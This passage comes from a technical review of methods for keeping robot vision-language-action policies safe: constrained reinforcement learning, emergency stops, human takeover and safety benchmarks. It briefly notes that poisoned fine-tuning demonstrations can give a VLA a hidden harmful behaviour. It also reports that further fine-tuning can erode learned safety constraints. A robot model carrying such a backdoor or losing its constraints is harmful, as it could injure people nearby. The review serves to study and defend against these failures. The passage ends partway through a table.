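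| Find and pick up | 61% / 43.4 | 45% / 18.2 | 64% / 8.1 |

Over the three tasks, the summed cost was 84 percent lower than FLaRe's, and average success was 3 percentage points higher. Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalties, but none that kept the cost within the budget matched the success rate of the adjustable λ.

About 70 percent of the reduction in cost came from corners, where it fell from 7.8 to 0.5 per run. The cost for dangerous equipment fell from 0.22 with the original SPOC to 0.02 with FLaRe, but was 0.065 with SafeVLA. These numbers are small, so the difference may be noise. But SafeVLA sets one budget for the sum of all five costs, so a robot can make up for touching a stove by bumping into walls less often.

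The worst runs also improved, although the method doesn't limit them directly. In the distribution Zhang and colleagues plotted, the highest cost was 358 for FLaRe and no more than 10 for SafeVLA. When they gave the robots practically impossible tasks, FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.7 as the robot kept colliding without making progress. SafeVLA's average was 2.2, and the robot often stopped moving when it found no way to succeed. Stopping is useful in a home, where people will ask for things that aren't there.

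Evidence that the policy learned safety in general is weaker. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 propose five new kinds of violation, and the cost for these was 0.5, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. But the original five checks already caught at least 95 percent of the same events, so the policy had trained against nearly all of them. When the lighting, wall colours or materials changed, the navigation cost rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the budget of 2.32. A policy that meets its budget in training may therefore exceed it in a house that looks different.

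Outside simulation, the paper reports one pick-up task on a robot with two arms and five-fingered hands. Software first converted the camera images into object positions, so the policy didn't have to process real images. The paper describes obstacle avoidance as effective and provides videos, but gives no success or collision rates.

### Switching between reward and recovery

With a single λ, the penalty is equally strong in every state. If the robot often collides in narrow hallways, λ rises, and training also makes the robot more cautious in open rooms. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, September 2026) instead decides for each state whether training should improve task performance or safety.

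A safety critic network estimates Q(o, a), the reachability value after taking action a given observation o. If Q is above a threshold δ, the robot can probably still avoid every violation, and the update uses only the task reward. If Q is at or below δ, the update excludes the task reward and shifts the policy toward actions with a higher Q. An adjustable multiplier remains, but it affects only states the critic marks as unsafe.

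The critic needs a safety margin for every image. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, supplies it by answering a rubric, a fixed list of questions with weights. For two of the test environments, the rubric was:

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot touching an obstacle? | 5 |
| Is it moving toward an obstacle? | 4 |
| How much room does it have to manoeuvre? | 3 |
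| How much of the obstacle is hidden? | 2 |

The model rates the danger on each question from 0 to 1, and the program adds the weighted ratings to get a score ρ between 0 and 19. It then calculates the margin as −(aρ + b), choosing a and b so that the margin is positive in safe runs and negative in unsafe ones as often as possible. This requires only one label per run for whether anything unsafe happened.

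Such labels are crude because every image from an unsafe run counts as unsafe, including those from long before the accident. The scores were also weak where they mattered most. On difficult images from just before contact, Tayal and Nambi found that an unsafe image scored as more dangerous than a safe one 51 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. This rose to 61 percent after a larger model suggested two more questions.

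Even so, ShieldVLA did better than SafeVLA in all five simulated environments. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost over 200 runs.

| Environment | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above | 8% / 45.7 | 22% / 2.7 | 32% / 1.3 |
| Small wheeled robot | 30% / 22.2 | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.9 |
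| Safety-CHORES, navigating | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.8 | 68% / 1.4 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 9.0 | 49% / 5.5 |
| Franka arm reaching past a cylinder | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.5 |

ShieldVLA's success rate averaged 50 percent, compared with 37 percent for SafeVLA. The paper gives an average cost reduction of 57 percent, but the five reductions in its table range from 21 to 74 percent and average 47. A third method, VisionCBF, had a slightly lower cost than ShieldVLA at navigating (1.2) but succeeded in only 24 percent of runs.

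SafeVLA succeeded in 87 percent of navigation runs in its own paper, where a run with violations could still count as a success, and in 59 percent under the stricter definition here. The average number of violations per run was almost the same in both, so the average of 1.8 seems to come from a large share of runs rather than a few bad ones.

Tayal and Nambi tested the switching rule on the wheeled robot by keeping the same critic and rubric but using Q as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty in every state. Success fell from 54 to 33 percent, while the cost rose only from 6.9 to 7.8. In this environment, the switch accounts for nearly all of the gain in success over SafeVLA, while the critic and its rubric account for most of the drop in cost.

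*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* uses a vision-language model more simply, adding the model's average score from each training round to the update of a single λ. The paper reports better safety but no anticipation of hazards. This makes sense because a single score per round does not identify which moments were dangerous.

ShieldVLA still leaves many violations. In the simulator, the wheeled robot can drive through the obstacle, and each tenth of a second inside it adds 1 to the cost. A cost of 6.9 therefore means the robot spent about 0.7 seconds there in an average run. The switch works only during training. In use, the VLA runs without any check on its actions, so ShieldVLA doesn't enforce a hard constraint, despite its name. Tayal and Nambi describe their safety results as empirical rather than formal and name tests on physical robots as the next step.

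### Colliding only in a video model

SafeVLA and ShieldVLA learn from violations that the policy itself commits, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a robot arm. *SafeDojo*, from June 2026, reports that training SafeVLA on one group of tabletop tasks produced 4,282 unsafe runs. SafeDojo instead trains the policy inside a world model that generates video. Given an image and a chunk of eight actions, the world model generates the eight images that should follow. The policy acts on these generated images, so new collisions happen only in the video.

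The world model still has to learn what a collision looks like, so the researchers trained it on runs recorded in an ordinary simulator. They used 1,500 runs, 750 with collisions, for each of the four SafeLIBERO task groups. They used the same runs to train a small network, the safety head, which takes the world model's compressed representation of the scene and the proposed chunk and outputs the probability of contact at each of the eight steps. A separate network uses the generated images to predict whether the robot has completed the task.

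The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Suppose a run has 240 steps, with a contact probability of 0.9 during an eight-step collision and 0.02 otherwise. The average over all steps would be only 0.05, but the average of the 16 highest would be 0.46, so even a short collision noticeably raises the cost of a long run. However, the constraint applies to the average cost over runs, which must not exceed 0.2, rather than to each run.

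For each update, the policy produces 16 runs from the same starting image. The program measures how far each run's reward and cost lie above or below the group's average, in standard deviations, and calculates

A = A_r − ηA_c,

where A_r is the result for reward, A_c the result for cost, and η plays the role of λ. Training makes the actions of runs with a positive A more likely. With η at its starting value of 0.2, a run with a reward one standard deviation above average and a cost two above average gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The policy would therefore learn to repeat a rather dangerous run because it made good progress. At η = 0.6, the same run gets −0.2.

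η can rise in response, but only slowly. If the average cost is 0.5, each update adds 0.015, and the whole training takes just 20 to 100 updates. The starting value therefore matters a lot. On one task, the safe success rate was 38 percent when η started at 0.1, 58 percent at 0.2 and 26 percent at 0.6. Letting η adapt instead of fixing it at 0.3 raised safe success only from 46 to 48 percent. In practice, η seems to work much like a penalty that the researchers chose by hand, which is what the Lagrangian method should avoid.

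### Training and filtering on the same model

*SafeDojo* also compares its method with SafeVLA's training and with AEGIS, the barrier filter for the gripper. It applies all three to the same VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, after fine-tuning it on collision-free demonstrations. In SafeLIBERO, the obstacle stands near the target object at Level I and in the robot's path at Level II. None of the methods trained on the Level II arrangement. The collision figures are averages over the 16 tasks at each level.

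| Level and method | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, OpenVLA-OFT alone | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| I, AEGIS | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| I, SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| I, SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| II, OpenVLA-OFT alone | 70.6% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| II, AEGIS | 88.5% | 33.1% | 30.5% |
| II, SafeVLA | 75.9% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| II, SafeDojo | 73.8% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

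The filter avoided the most collisions at both levels, while the trained policies completed far more tasks. At Level II, SafeDojo's training raised collision avoidance by 3 percentage points over the original model, while the filter raised it by 18.

SafeDojo's main result is a safe success rate 8.25 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's at Level I. Most of this gain comes from finishing more tasks, since the two methods avoided collisions about equally often. At Level II, their safe success rates differed by 0.1 points. SafeDojo trained a separate policy for each task, whereas SafeVLA apparently used one for each group of four tasks, so specialisation may explain part of SafeDojo's advantage.

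In this comparison, the AEGIS filter lowered OpenVLA-OFT's task success by about 20 percentage points, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it raised π0.5's by 17 points. This is possibly because OpenVLA-OFT recovers less well when the filter pushes it off its usual path. The comparison didn't test a filter on a policy trained with safety constraints, which might need fewer corrections and so leave its usual path less often.

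The researchers also tested all the methods on real Franka arms. In each of five tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster, a box stood in the way. They adapted the system with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and collected no unsafe data on the robot. Each method had 10 trials per task, or 50 in total.

| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT alone | 10 | 5 |
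| AEGIS | 9 | 8 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 |
| WoVR | 33 | 11 |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 |

WoVR also trains in a world model but has no safety cost. Its robot touched the box in 22 of the 33 trials it completed, compared with 3 of 38 for SafeDojo. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, even with only ten trials per task. This result is the best evidence so far that a VLA can learn to avoid collisions without having any on the real robot.

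However, the box never moved, and nobody was in the robot's way. The results don't include how often the robot touched the box in trials it didn't complete. The safety head learned only whether contact occurred, so it treats a light touch and a hard blow alike and doesn't measure how close the robot came to the box. *SafeDojo* recommends adding runtime monitoring and human oversight.

### Does the constraint survive further fine-tuning?

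Developers often fine-tune a VLA again for a new customer or task, which may remove a safety constraint that exists only in the network's weights. Ordinary imitation has no cost term, and OpenVLA-OFT collided in 36 percent of Level I runs even after training on collision-free demonstrations. Recap restarts from the pretrained model in each round, so a constraint learned in one round would be lost unless developers trained it again.

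Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether safety training survives later fine-tuning on a robot policy. SafeVLA, ShieldVLA and SafeDojo report results from right after safety training. A simple test would be to fine-tune a SafeVLA policy on a few hundred ordinary demonstrations of a new task, then measure its safety violations on the old tasks again.

Research on related models suggests that further training could weaken a policy's learned safety constraints. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) explains that fine-tuning a language model can weaken its safety training even when the new data is harmless, because training may change parameters that the safe behaviour depends on. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports a similar loss in models that also process images. But safety in these models mostly means refusing harmful requests, and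 a robot's learned habit of steering around glasses might be easier or harder to lose.

*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) did not study safety, but it measured how well a robot model's internal representations kept the meaning-related structure from pretraining, at seven points during 30,000 steps of fine-tuning. This measure dropped sharply at first, recovered only partly and then fell again. Success on familiar tasks rose almost throughout, while success on altered versions of the tasks rose and then fell, so testing only the familiar tasks would have missed the decline.

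Task scores can also hide deliberate tampering. Li and colleagues warn that a few manipulated demonstrations in the fine-tuning data can give a VLA a hidden harmful behaviour without lowering its normal performance.

Developers therefore need to repeat the collision tests after every round of fine-tuning, including tests with obstacles that the new task doesn't involve. They could also keep the cost term in all later training, but a customer who fine-tunes with only 50 demonstrations may not have a simulator or recorded collisions from which to calculate it.

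## Can a person stop or correct the robot in time?

A customer who cannot repeat the collision tests after fine-tuning can still have someone stand beside the robot with a stop button. The button works whatever the policy has learned, but the robot keeps moving until the supervisor notices a problem and reacts. Many supervisors also correct the robot to produce training data, as in Recap and HIL-SERL, and teaching well may mean letting the robot go wrong for longer than they would if their only job were safety.

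### Stopping the robot or taking it over

A person triggers an emergency stop. The robot maker ABB defines it as a state that overrides every other control, removes power from the motors and lasts until somebody resets it by hand. *Robot stopping functions*, part of a robot manual, adds that it complements other safeguards and must not replace them. A protective stop doesn't need a person because, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the signal can come from a presence-sensing device, such as the laser scanners described earlier. When a person takes over by teleoperation, the motors stay on and the person's commands replace the policy's or add to them.

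IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The table shows how Universal Robots uses them.

| Category | How the robot stops | Motor power | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled, with each joint braking as fast as it can | Off immediately | Faults and exceeded safety limits |
| 1 | Controlled, along the programmed path | Off once the robot stands still | Emergency stop |
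| 2 | Controlled, then holds its position | Stays on | Protective stop |

The emergency stop on ABB's IRB 2600 arm is category 0 by default, so the same red button can do different things on different robots. The difference matters near obstacles because, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, an arm can deviate from its path during a category 0 stop, possibly leaving a path that a filter had checked for collisions. A category 1 stop avoids this but needs working motors and a working controller, which is presumably why faults trigger a category 0 stop instead.

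### When cutting the power causes a fall

A humanoid stays upright only because its motors constantly adjust how its feet push on the ground, so a category 0 stop, which immediately cuts power to the motors, would make a standing humanoid collapse. ISO is drafting a standard for such machines, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

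Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, therefore use a fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. They ask, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" The answer depends on the robot's state x when somebody presses it:

V(x) = P(the robot reaches the stance in time, without a fall or forbidden collision | stop pressed in state x)

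To estimate V, the researchers recorded states from a real robot, ran the fallback controller from those states in a simulator, and trained a network on the outcomes. Most stops succeed, so the program runs most further simulations from states where the network predicts poorly. The monitor can also trigger the stop by itself when V drops below a threshold, while the robot can still stop safely.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a fallback for when the robot is unlikely to stop upright. Two networks estimate whether it can still stop. If either estimate is unfavourable, the robot switches to damping, where the motors only resist movement and the robot goes down. The stopping policy succeeded in 96.4 percent of 179,650 simulated starts taken from recorded human motion. Its success rate stayed above 94 percent at speeds below 2 metres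 per second, but the policy became unreliable at around 2 to 3 metres per second.

The check approved 3.89 percent of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78 percent of its approvals were correct. If both figures cover all the starts, the check must also have rejected about a third of the stops that would have succeeded. Each of those rejections would send the robot to the floor needlessly. Long and colleagues also triggered stops at the riskiest moments of 59 simulated motions, including dancing, fighting and running. The stop failed in 9 of 510 trials with the easier motions and in all 30 trials with the hardest ones.

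Four-legged robots also need room to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of a four-legged robot to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground, and possibly more on slopes. The robot has a remote stop, but its emergency button is on its rear, so anyone pressing that button is within the stopping distance.

### How far the robot travels first

Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, its supervisor needs 0.7 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.2 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. It travels 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 metres before braking and ½ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 metres while braking, or 0.40 metres in total. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* charts how braking time varies with speed, load and how far the arm is extended. But doubling the braking time in this example would add only 0.05 metres, so the supervisor's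 reaction time matters far more.

The 0.7 seconds is an assumption, and measured values differ widely. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, had nine men press a button whenever a robot arm moved past its expected stopping point. The men took about 0.40 seconds to react when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and about 0.25 seconds when it moved at 45, probably because the faster movement was easier to see. The arm still overran further at the higher speed, by 10.9 centimetres compared with 6.

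Those men were waiting for an error. The same paper describes a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues in which participants pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but the arm moved toward them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press the stop button, and a response two standard deviations slower would take 1.42 seconds. The table applies these times to the example arm.

| Supervisor | Reaction time (s) | Travel at 0.5 m/s, including braking (m) |
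|---|---|---|
| Expecting an error | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Surprised, average | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Assumed in the example | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Surprised, slow | 1.42 | 0.76 |

Sugimoto and colleagues estimated that a worker's face may be 20 to 30 centimetres from the robot they are programming. At 14 centimetres per second, the speed limit that Japan's industrial safety association recommended, the arm would stop after about 20 centimetres even with the slow response. At 25 centimetres per second, the limit in the American standard of the time, it would travel more than 35 centimetres. Helander and colleagues call the higher limit "clearly arbitrary".

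These times also assume that the button is within easy reach. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) found that twelve men holding a control unit took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds to move a hand to its stop button after noticing the error. For a button further away, Helander and colleagues estimate the reach time with Fitts' law, T = I·log₂(D/S + 0.5), where D is the distance to the button, S is its size and I is a constant between 0.07 and 0.12 seconds. By this formula, reaching a 2.5-centimetre button 40 centimetres away takes 0.28 to 0.49 seconds. If the button is on the far wall, walking to it takes longer than all the other steps combined.

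None of these experiments tested a supervisor who was looking elsewhere, which is normal for someone in charge of several robots. *Attune* (2026) describes a tool that records where operators look while watching several robots, and its user study found that gaze patterns varied. Gaze patterns don't give a reaction time, but a rough calculation shows how much delay divided attention could add. Suppose a supervisor looks at four robots in turn, for 2 seconds each. If a robot makes a mistake just after the supervisor looks away, 6 seconds pass before they look at it again. The example arm could travel 3 metres in that time, so it would probably have hit whatever was in its way. The average delay of 2.25 seconds would still add more than a metre of travel.

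An automatic distance monitor with the 0.15-second reaction time used earlier is faster than any of these people. A person is more useful against hazards that develop over seconds, such as a pan left on a hot stove or a robot carrying a knife toward a child's room.

### Turning corrections into training data

Taking over can save a task, and it also shows the robot what to do in a situation that its own mistakes created. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such situations. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a method from 2011, lets the policy run and asks an expert for the right action in each state it reaches. This requires an expert who can label every moment without controlling the robot. Human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, from 2019, is more practical:

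1. The policy controls the robot while a person watches.
2. The person takes over when they think it necessary, and hands control back afterwards.
3. The program adds the person's actions to the training data and trains the policy to imitate them. The robot then tries again.

HG-DAgger treats every correction as worth imitating, though people fumble too. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that operators acted consistently when picking up a decorative knot but inconsistently when hanging it on a small hook. Their method, SiLRI, trains a network to predict both the average human action β(s) in state s and how much people's actions vary there, σ(s). The policy's action π(s) then has to satisfy roughly

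‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κ·σ(s),

where κ is a constant. Where people agree, the policy has to stay close to them. Where they don't, it can look for something better by reinforcement learning. The program enforces this with a Lagrange multiplier, as SafeVLA does for violations, but here a network gives each state its own value λ(s). Training minimises

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)·‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s)),

where Q is the expected future reward. When the robot was learning to open a cabinet, the average λ first rose above 1, which gave imitation more than half the weight. It later settled at around 0.3, or 23 percent. This constraint limits how far the policy departs from human behaviour. It has no term for collisions or force.

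Zhao, Jin and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with real arms, starting from 20 demonstrations each. SiLRI reached 90 percent success in at most half the time HIL-SERL took. On the knot task, SiLRI reached a steady 100 percent after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40 percent as it imitated more poor corrections. HG-DAgger closed a bin's lid in 93 percent of trials when the bin stayed in place, but in only 7 percent when somebody moved the bin as the gripper approached. Moving the bin lowered SiLRI's success rate from 100 to 93 percent.

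### BEE: a correction as a change to the VLA's proposal

SiLRI trains a small policy without a VLA. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) keeps a fine-tuned VLA, π0.5, frozen and trains a small network that adjusts the VLA's action chunks, much as RL Token does. When a person takes over, the program stores the VLA's proposed action ã and the person's action a_H. A correction model learns to predict the difference, a_H − ã, and how much it varies for each joint.

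Let âᵢ be the predicted human action for dimension i of the chunk and σᵢ its predicted spread. With D dimensions in total, the constraint on the policy's action a is

(1/D)·Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²/σᵢ² ≤ ε

People's corrections to the arm as it plugged in a phone charger varied about three times as much for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent one. The same deviation therefore counts about nine times as much on the most consistent joint. SiLRI sets a single limit per state, so it can't account for this difference between joints.

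The robot had 90 attempts at each real task, and about 20 of them were used to collect human corrections in advance. The intervention rate is the share of control steps during training in which a person moved the robot. The table shows success over 60 trials per task, then the intervention rate.

| Task | π0.5 alone | RL Token | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% / 22.5% | 100% / 12.2% |
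| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 22% / 62.1% | 85% / 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% / 85.3% | 90% / 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% / 26.2% | 90% / 27.4% |

BEE averaged 91.2 percent success, compared with 57.5 percent for RL Token. The comparison mostly measures how fast the methods learn, because RL Token reached 97 percent on the charger task with about three times as much data. Zhao, Yan and colleagues also had to reimplement RL Token because no public version existed. Imitating corrections with DAgger lowered the charger policy's success from 90 to 63 percent.

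A person may still have to intervene often during training. On the cloth task, a person controlled the robot for nearly two thirds of BEE's training steps. HIL-SERL and SiLRI, which started without a pretrained VLA, failed completely on the snack and bowl tasks within this budget, even though the operator controlled the robot more than 90 percent of the time.

### Taking over without dropping the drill

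A human takeover can cause an accident. Suppose a robot hand is holding an electric drill while the operator's hand, in a sensor glove, is open. If the controller starts copying the glove as soon as the operator takes over, the robot hand opens and drops the drill. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this sudden change a gesture jump.

After an operator takes over, HandITL copies how their fingers move instead of the fingers' absolute position, so the robot's hand stays still if the operator's does. For the arms, it adds the operator's wrist velocity to the motion that the vision-language-action model (VLA) commands. The operator's commands dominate in full takeover, while in copilot mode the VLA mainly controls the robot and the operator makes small corrections.

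On a task with a bread clip, HandITL reduced the jump in the hand command by 99.8 percent compared with copying the glove directly. In a separate test that started with the operator already in control, failed grasps of small parts fell from 8 to 1 over 10 trials. But operators pressed the drill's trigger in 8 of 10 trials with HandITL, compared with 10 of 10 with ordinary teleoperation. They had no sense of touch and needed time to get used to the finger mapping.

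Li, Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a VLA on one hour of corrections, using a process like HG-DAgger. Its average score over three long tasks was 19 percent higher than with an hour of new ordinary demonstrations. Copilot corrections generally worked best, probably because they kept the robot closer to its usual behaviour. In copilot mode, however, the operator's correction fades to zero when they hold still, and the VLA carries on. Somebody who freezes in alarm therefore doesn't stop the robot, so operators still need a separate stop control.

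Even a smooth takeover may not save the task. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI model rather than a person supervised a robot policy. With supervision, the robot completed 37 of 85 scenes that the policy had failed alone, but failed 11 that the policy had completed alone. The supervisor had intervened in all 11. In three of them, the corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, preventing a second attempt. In another, the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula it was already using.

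### Watching for failure rather than danger

BEE's operators took over when the robot was about to fail in a way it couldn't recover from, and HandITL's took over when they expected a failure. Neither rule covers a robot that is doing its task well but swinging close to someone's face.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues told their operators that after a severe deviation, such as an arm heading somewhere unrelated to the task, they should let the robot explore until the attempt timed out. If the same deviation happened twice in the same place, the operator should step in earlier on the next attempt. Waiting makes sense for learning, because constant help makes the policy dependent on it. The robot could explore only within set boundaries. For closing the bin, its hand had to stay in a space of about 21 by 22 by 19 centimetres, though it could turn freely. But the instructions teach people to wait when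 a robot does something unexpected, which is when a safety supervisor should step in.

People also hold back without being told to. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied people supervising a mobile robot exploring an area. Participants mostly stepped in because the robot was stuck or inefficient, and experts gave it more time than novices did. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. That wait is reasonable when a robot is stuck but far too long when it is pressing on a person.

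Supervisors who do watch for danger may misjudge it. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) assumes that people predict a robot's motion with an inaccurate mental model and so intervene when the robot is safe. Needless interventions fell significantly when the robots' behavior matched the supervisor's idea of safety. The same inaccurate model could also make a supervisor miss a real danger, and a newly fine-tuned VLA is especially hard to predict.

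### When interventions become rare

As the policy improves, its supervisor needs to intervene less often. In Helander and colleagues' experiment, 3 of every 20 to 30 movements were errors, and the men had practised beforehand. Someone watching a reliable robot may see one dangerous movement a month, so the 0.25-second reaction time is a poor guide to how they would perform.

Boredom is only part of the problem. Helander and colleagues model the decision to press the button with signal detection theory, in which an ideal observer acts when the evidence for danger exceeds

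β = g·(1 − p)/p

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous, and g is how bad a needless stop is relative to a missed danger. The evidence is how many times more likely the observed movement would be if it were dangerous than if it were safe. Suppose a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, so g is 0.001. If 1 movement in 100 is dangerous, β is about 0.1, and the supervisor should stop the robot even when the evidence favours safety by almost ten to one. If 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, β is about 10, and the supervisor should wait until the evidence favours danger by about ten to one. Waiting for that evidence takes time, so even a perfectly attentive supervisor responds later as dangerous movements become rarer. Real people adjust less than the theory predicts, but pressure to keep a production line moving raises g and delays them further.

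A falling intervention rate may therefore mean that the robot needs less help or that the supervisor is noticing fewer errors. Fewer corrections also provide less training data, and Zhao, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that BEE's estimates are less reliable where corrections are sparse. Employers could insert harmless test errors, as the laboratory experiments did, to keep supervisors in practice and measure their reaction times.

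### Counting the collisions that people prevent

The SiLRI, BEE and HandITL papers report task success, and most also report intervention rates, but none reports how many collisions or injuries the supervisors prevented. Their results are good evidence that corrections help robots learn, but they provide almost no evidence of how well a supervisor protects people. Intervention rates don't measure this protection, because they count a takeover that keeps the robot from dropping a snack packet the same as one that prevents a finger injury.

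The missing number is how often the robot would have hit something if nobody had stepped in. Researchers could estimate it without letting any accidents happen by combining BEE's record of what the VLA proposed at each takeover with Sun and colleagues' method of restarting a simulator from recorded robot states. A paired test like the one in *Body and Soul*, with collisions as the outcome, would also count the accidents that takeovers cause.

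## How much do the tests prove?

Most collision counts for filters and trained policies come from simulation. Li and colleagues list 17 safety benchmarks for VLAs and similar systems, 15 of which run only in simulation. The two that include physical robots test whether an attacker's instructions can get a robot to do harm. A simulator makes it easy to do thousands of runs and records every contact, but a benchmark counts only the events its designers chose.

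### Obstacles, corners and stoves

Most of the filter results come from SafeLIBERO, the tabletop tasks with an obstacle near the target (Level I) or in the robot's path (Level II). Hu and colleagues took four tasks from each of LIBERO's four groups. Spatial tasks vary where the object starts, Goal tasks vary where it has to go, and Object tasks vary what the robot picks up. Long tasks require two placements in a row. Object positions vary at random between runs. A run continues after a collision and lasts at most 15 seconds, or 27.5 seconds for Long tasks.

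The benchmark counts only collisions as violations. Its scenes contain no people, and a nudge counts the same as a hard blow. Papers also apply the benchmark differently. Zhen and colleagues counted a collision when any object moved more than a centimetre, while *SafeDojo* counts contact with the obstacle. In *SafeDojo*'s comparison, AEGIS's runs on Long tasks never averaged more than 500 steps, while SafeVLA's averaged 584 on one task. AEGIS therefore seems to have been allowed only 500 steps, which may have reduced its successes.

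Li and colleagues warn that the original LIBERO tests a policy on almost the same scenes it was trained on, so a score above 90 percent can reflect memorisation. SafeLIBERO adds obstacles, but the π0.5 model that Hu and colleagues tested had been fine-tuned on LIBERO. Their results are therefore little evidence of how the robot would behave in a kitchen it has never seen.

None of the five hazards in Safety-CHORES, the simulated household benchmark, involves a person. Zhang and colleagues add 1 to the cost for every step the robot spends colliding in a tight corner or mishandling dangerous equipment, but only 1 per event for the other three hazards. Scraping along a corner for 40 steps therefore adds 40 to the cost, while knocking a knife off a table adds 1.

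The checks are also narrower than their names suggest. In the paper's sample code, a collision counts as a corner violation only if the robot can reach little of the surrounding floor. The equipment check requires the object's state to change, as when the robot switches on a stove, so it apparently would not count an arm resting against a stove that is already hot.

*Tripwire* (November 2026) counts contacts with a person. With a policy called XR running alone, the robot touched the person in 86 of 168 scenes. This fell to 66 with an ordinary language-model agent in charge, and to 32 when the agent could also write its own conditions for interrupting the robot. These counts do not distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

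### Judging danger without moving

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model recognises danger. The first version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), compared models' decisions with written rules for robots. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 text scenarios and 287 generated videos based on American hospital reports of injuries. It also has 164 images for testing whether a model respects physical limits. For example, the prompt states that the robot can lift 10 kilograms per arm, and the model has to point to the items the robot may lift. Pointing to a forbidden object in the image counts as a violation.

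In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury from a text description an average of 92.3 percent of the time. The top score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74 percent. In tests with images, models broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury differed from the human answer by an average of 0.75 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 37 centimetres in that time.

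Those models are now several generations old. The latest ASIMOV benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a model directing a VLA refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new reasoning model beats its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests similar decisions by language models that direct humanoids, using rules based on ISO 10218-2.

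Such tests are useful for hazards that are hard to define as a distance, such as handing someone a knife blade-first. But Li and colleagues describe another benchmark, AgentSafe, in which many agents recognised a hazard and then failed to plan or act safely. None of the ASIMOV scores above measures how hard a robot arm presses or how soon it stops.

### Four scores that can disagree

Task success measures whether the robot finishes the task, even if it collides with something along the way. The collision avoidance rate measures how often the robot avoids collisions, whether or not it finishes. Safe success requires the robot to finish without a collision. Cumulative cost adds up the violations in a run.

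The task success and collision avoidance scores give only a range for safe success. Without rotation, Hu and colleagues report 68.1 percent task success and 77.9 percent avoidance for AEGIS, so 22.1 percent of runs had a collision. Safe success was between 46 percent (68.1 − 22.1), if every collision happened in a successful run, and 68.1 percent, if every collision happened in a failed run. The later re-runs, at about 50 and 54 percent, fall near the lower end of that range.

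A change to the robot can improve one score and worsen another. The first row below comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the other two come from individual Level I tasks in *SafeDojo*.

| Change | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Training SPOC on task reward alone, for fetching | Task success, 14% to 61% | Average cost, 14.0 to 43.4 |
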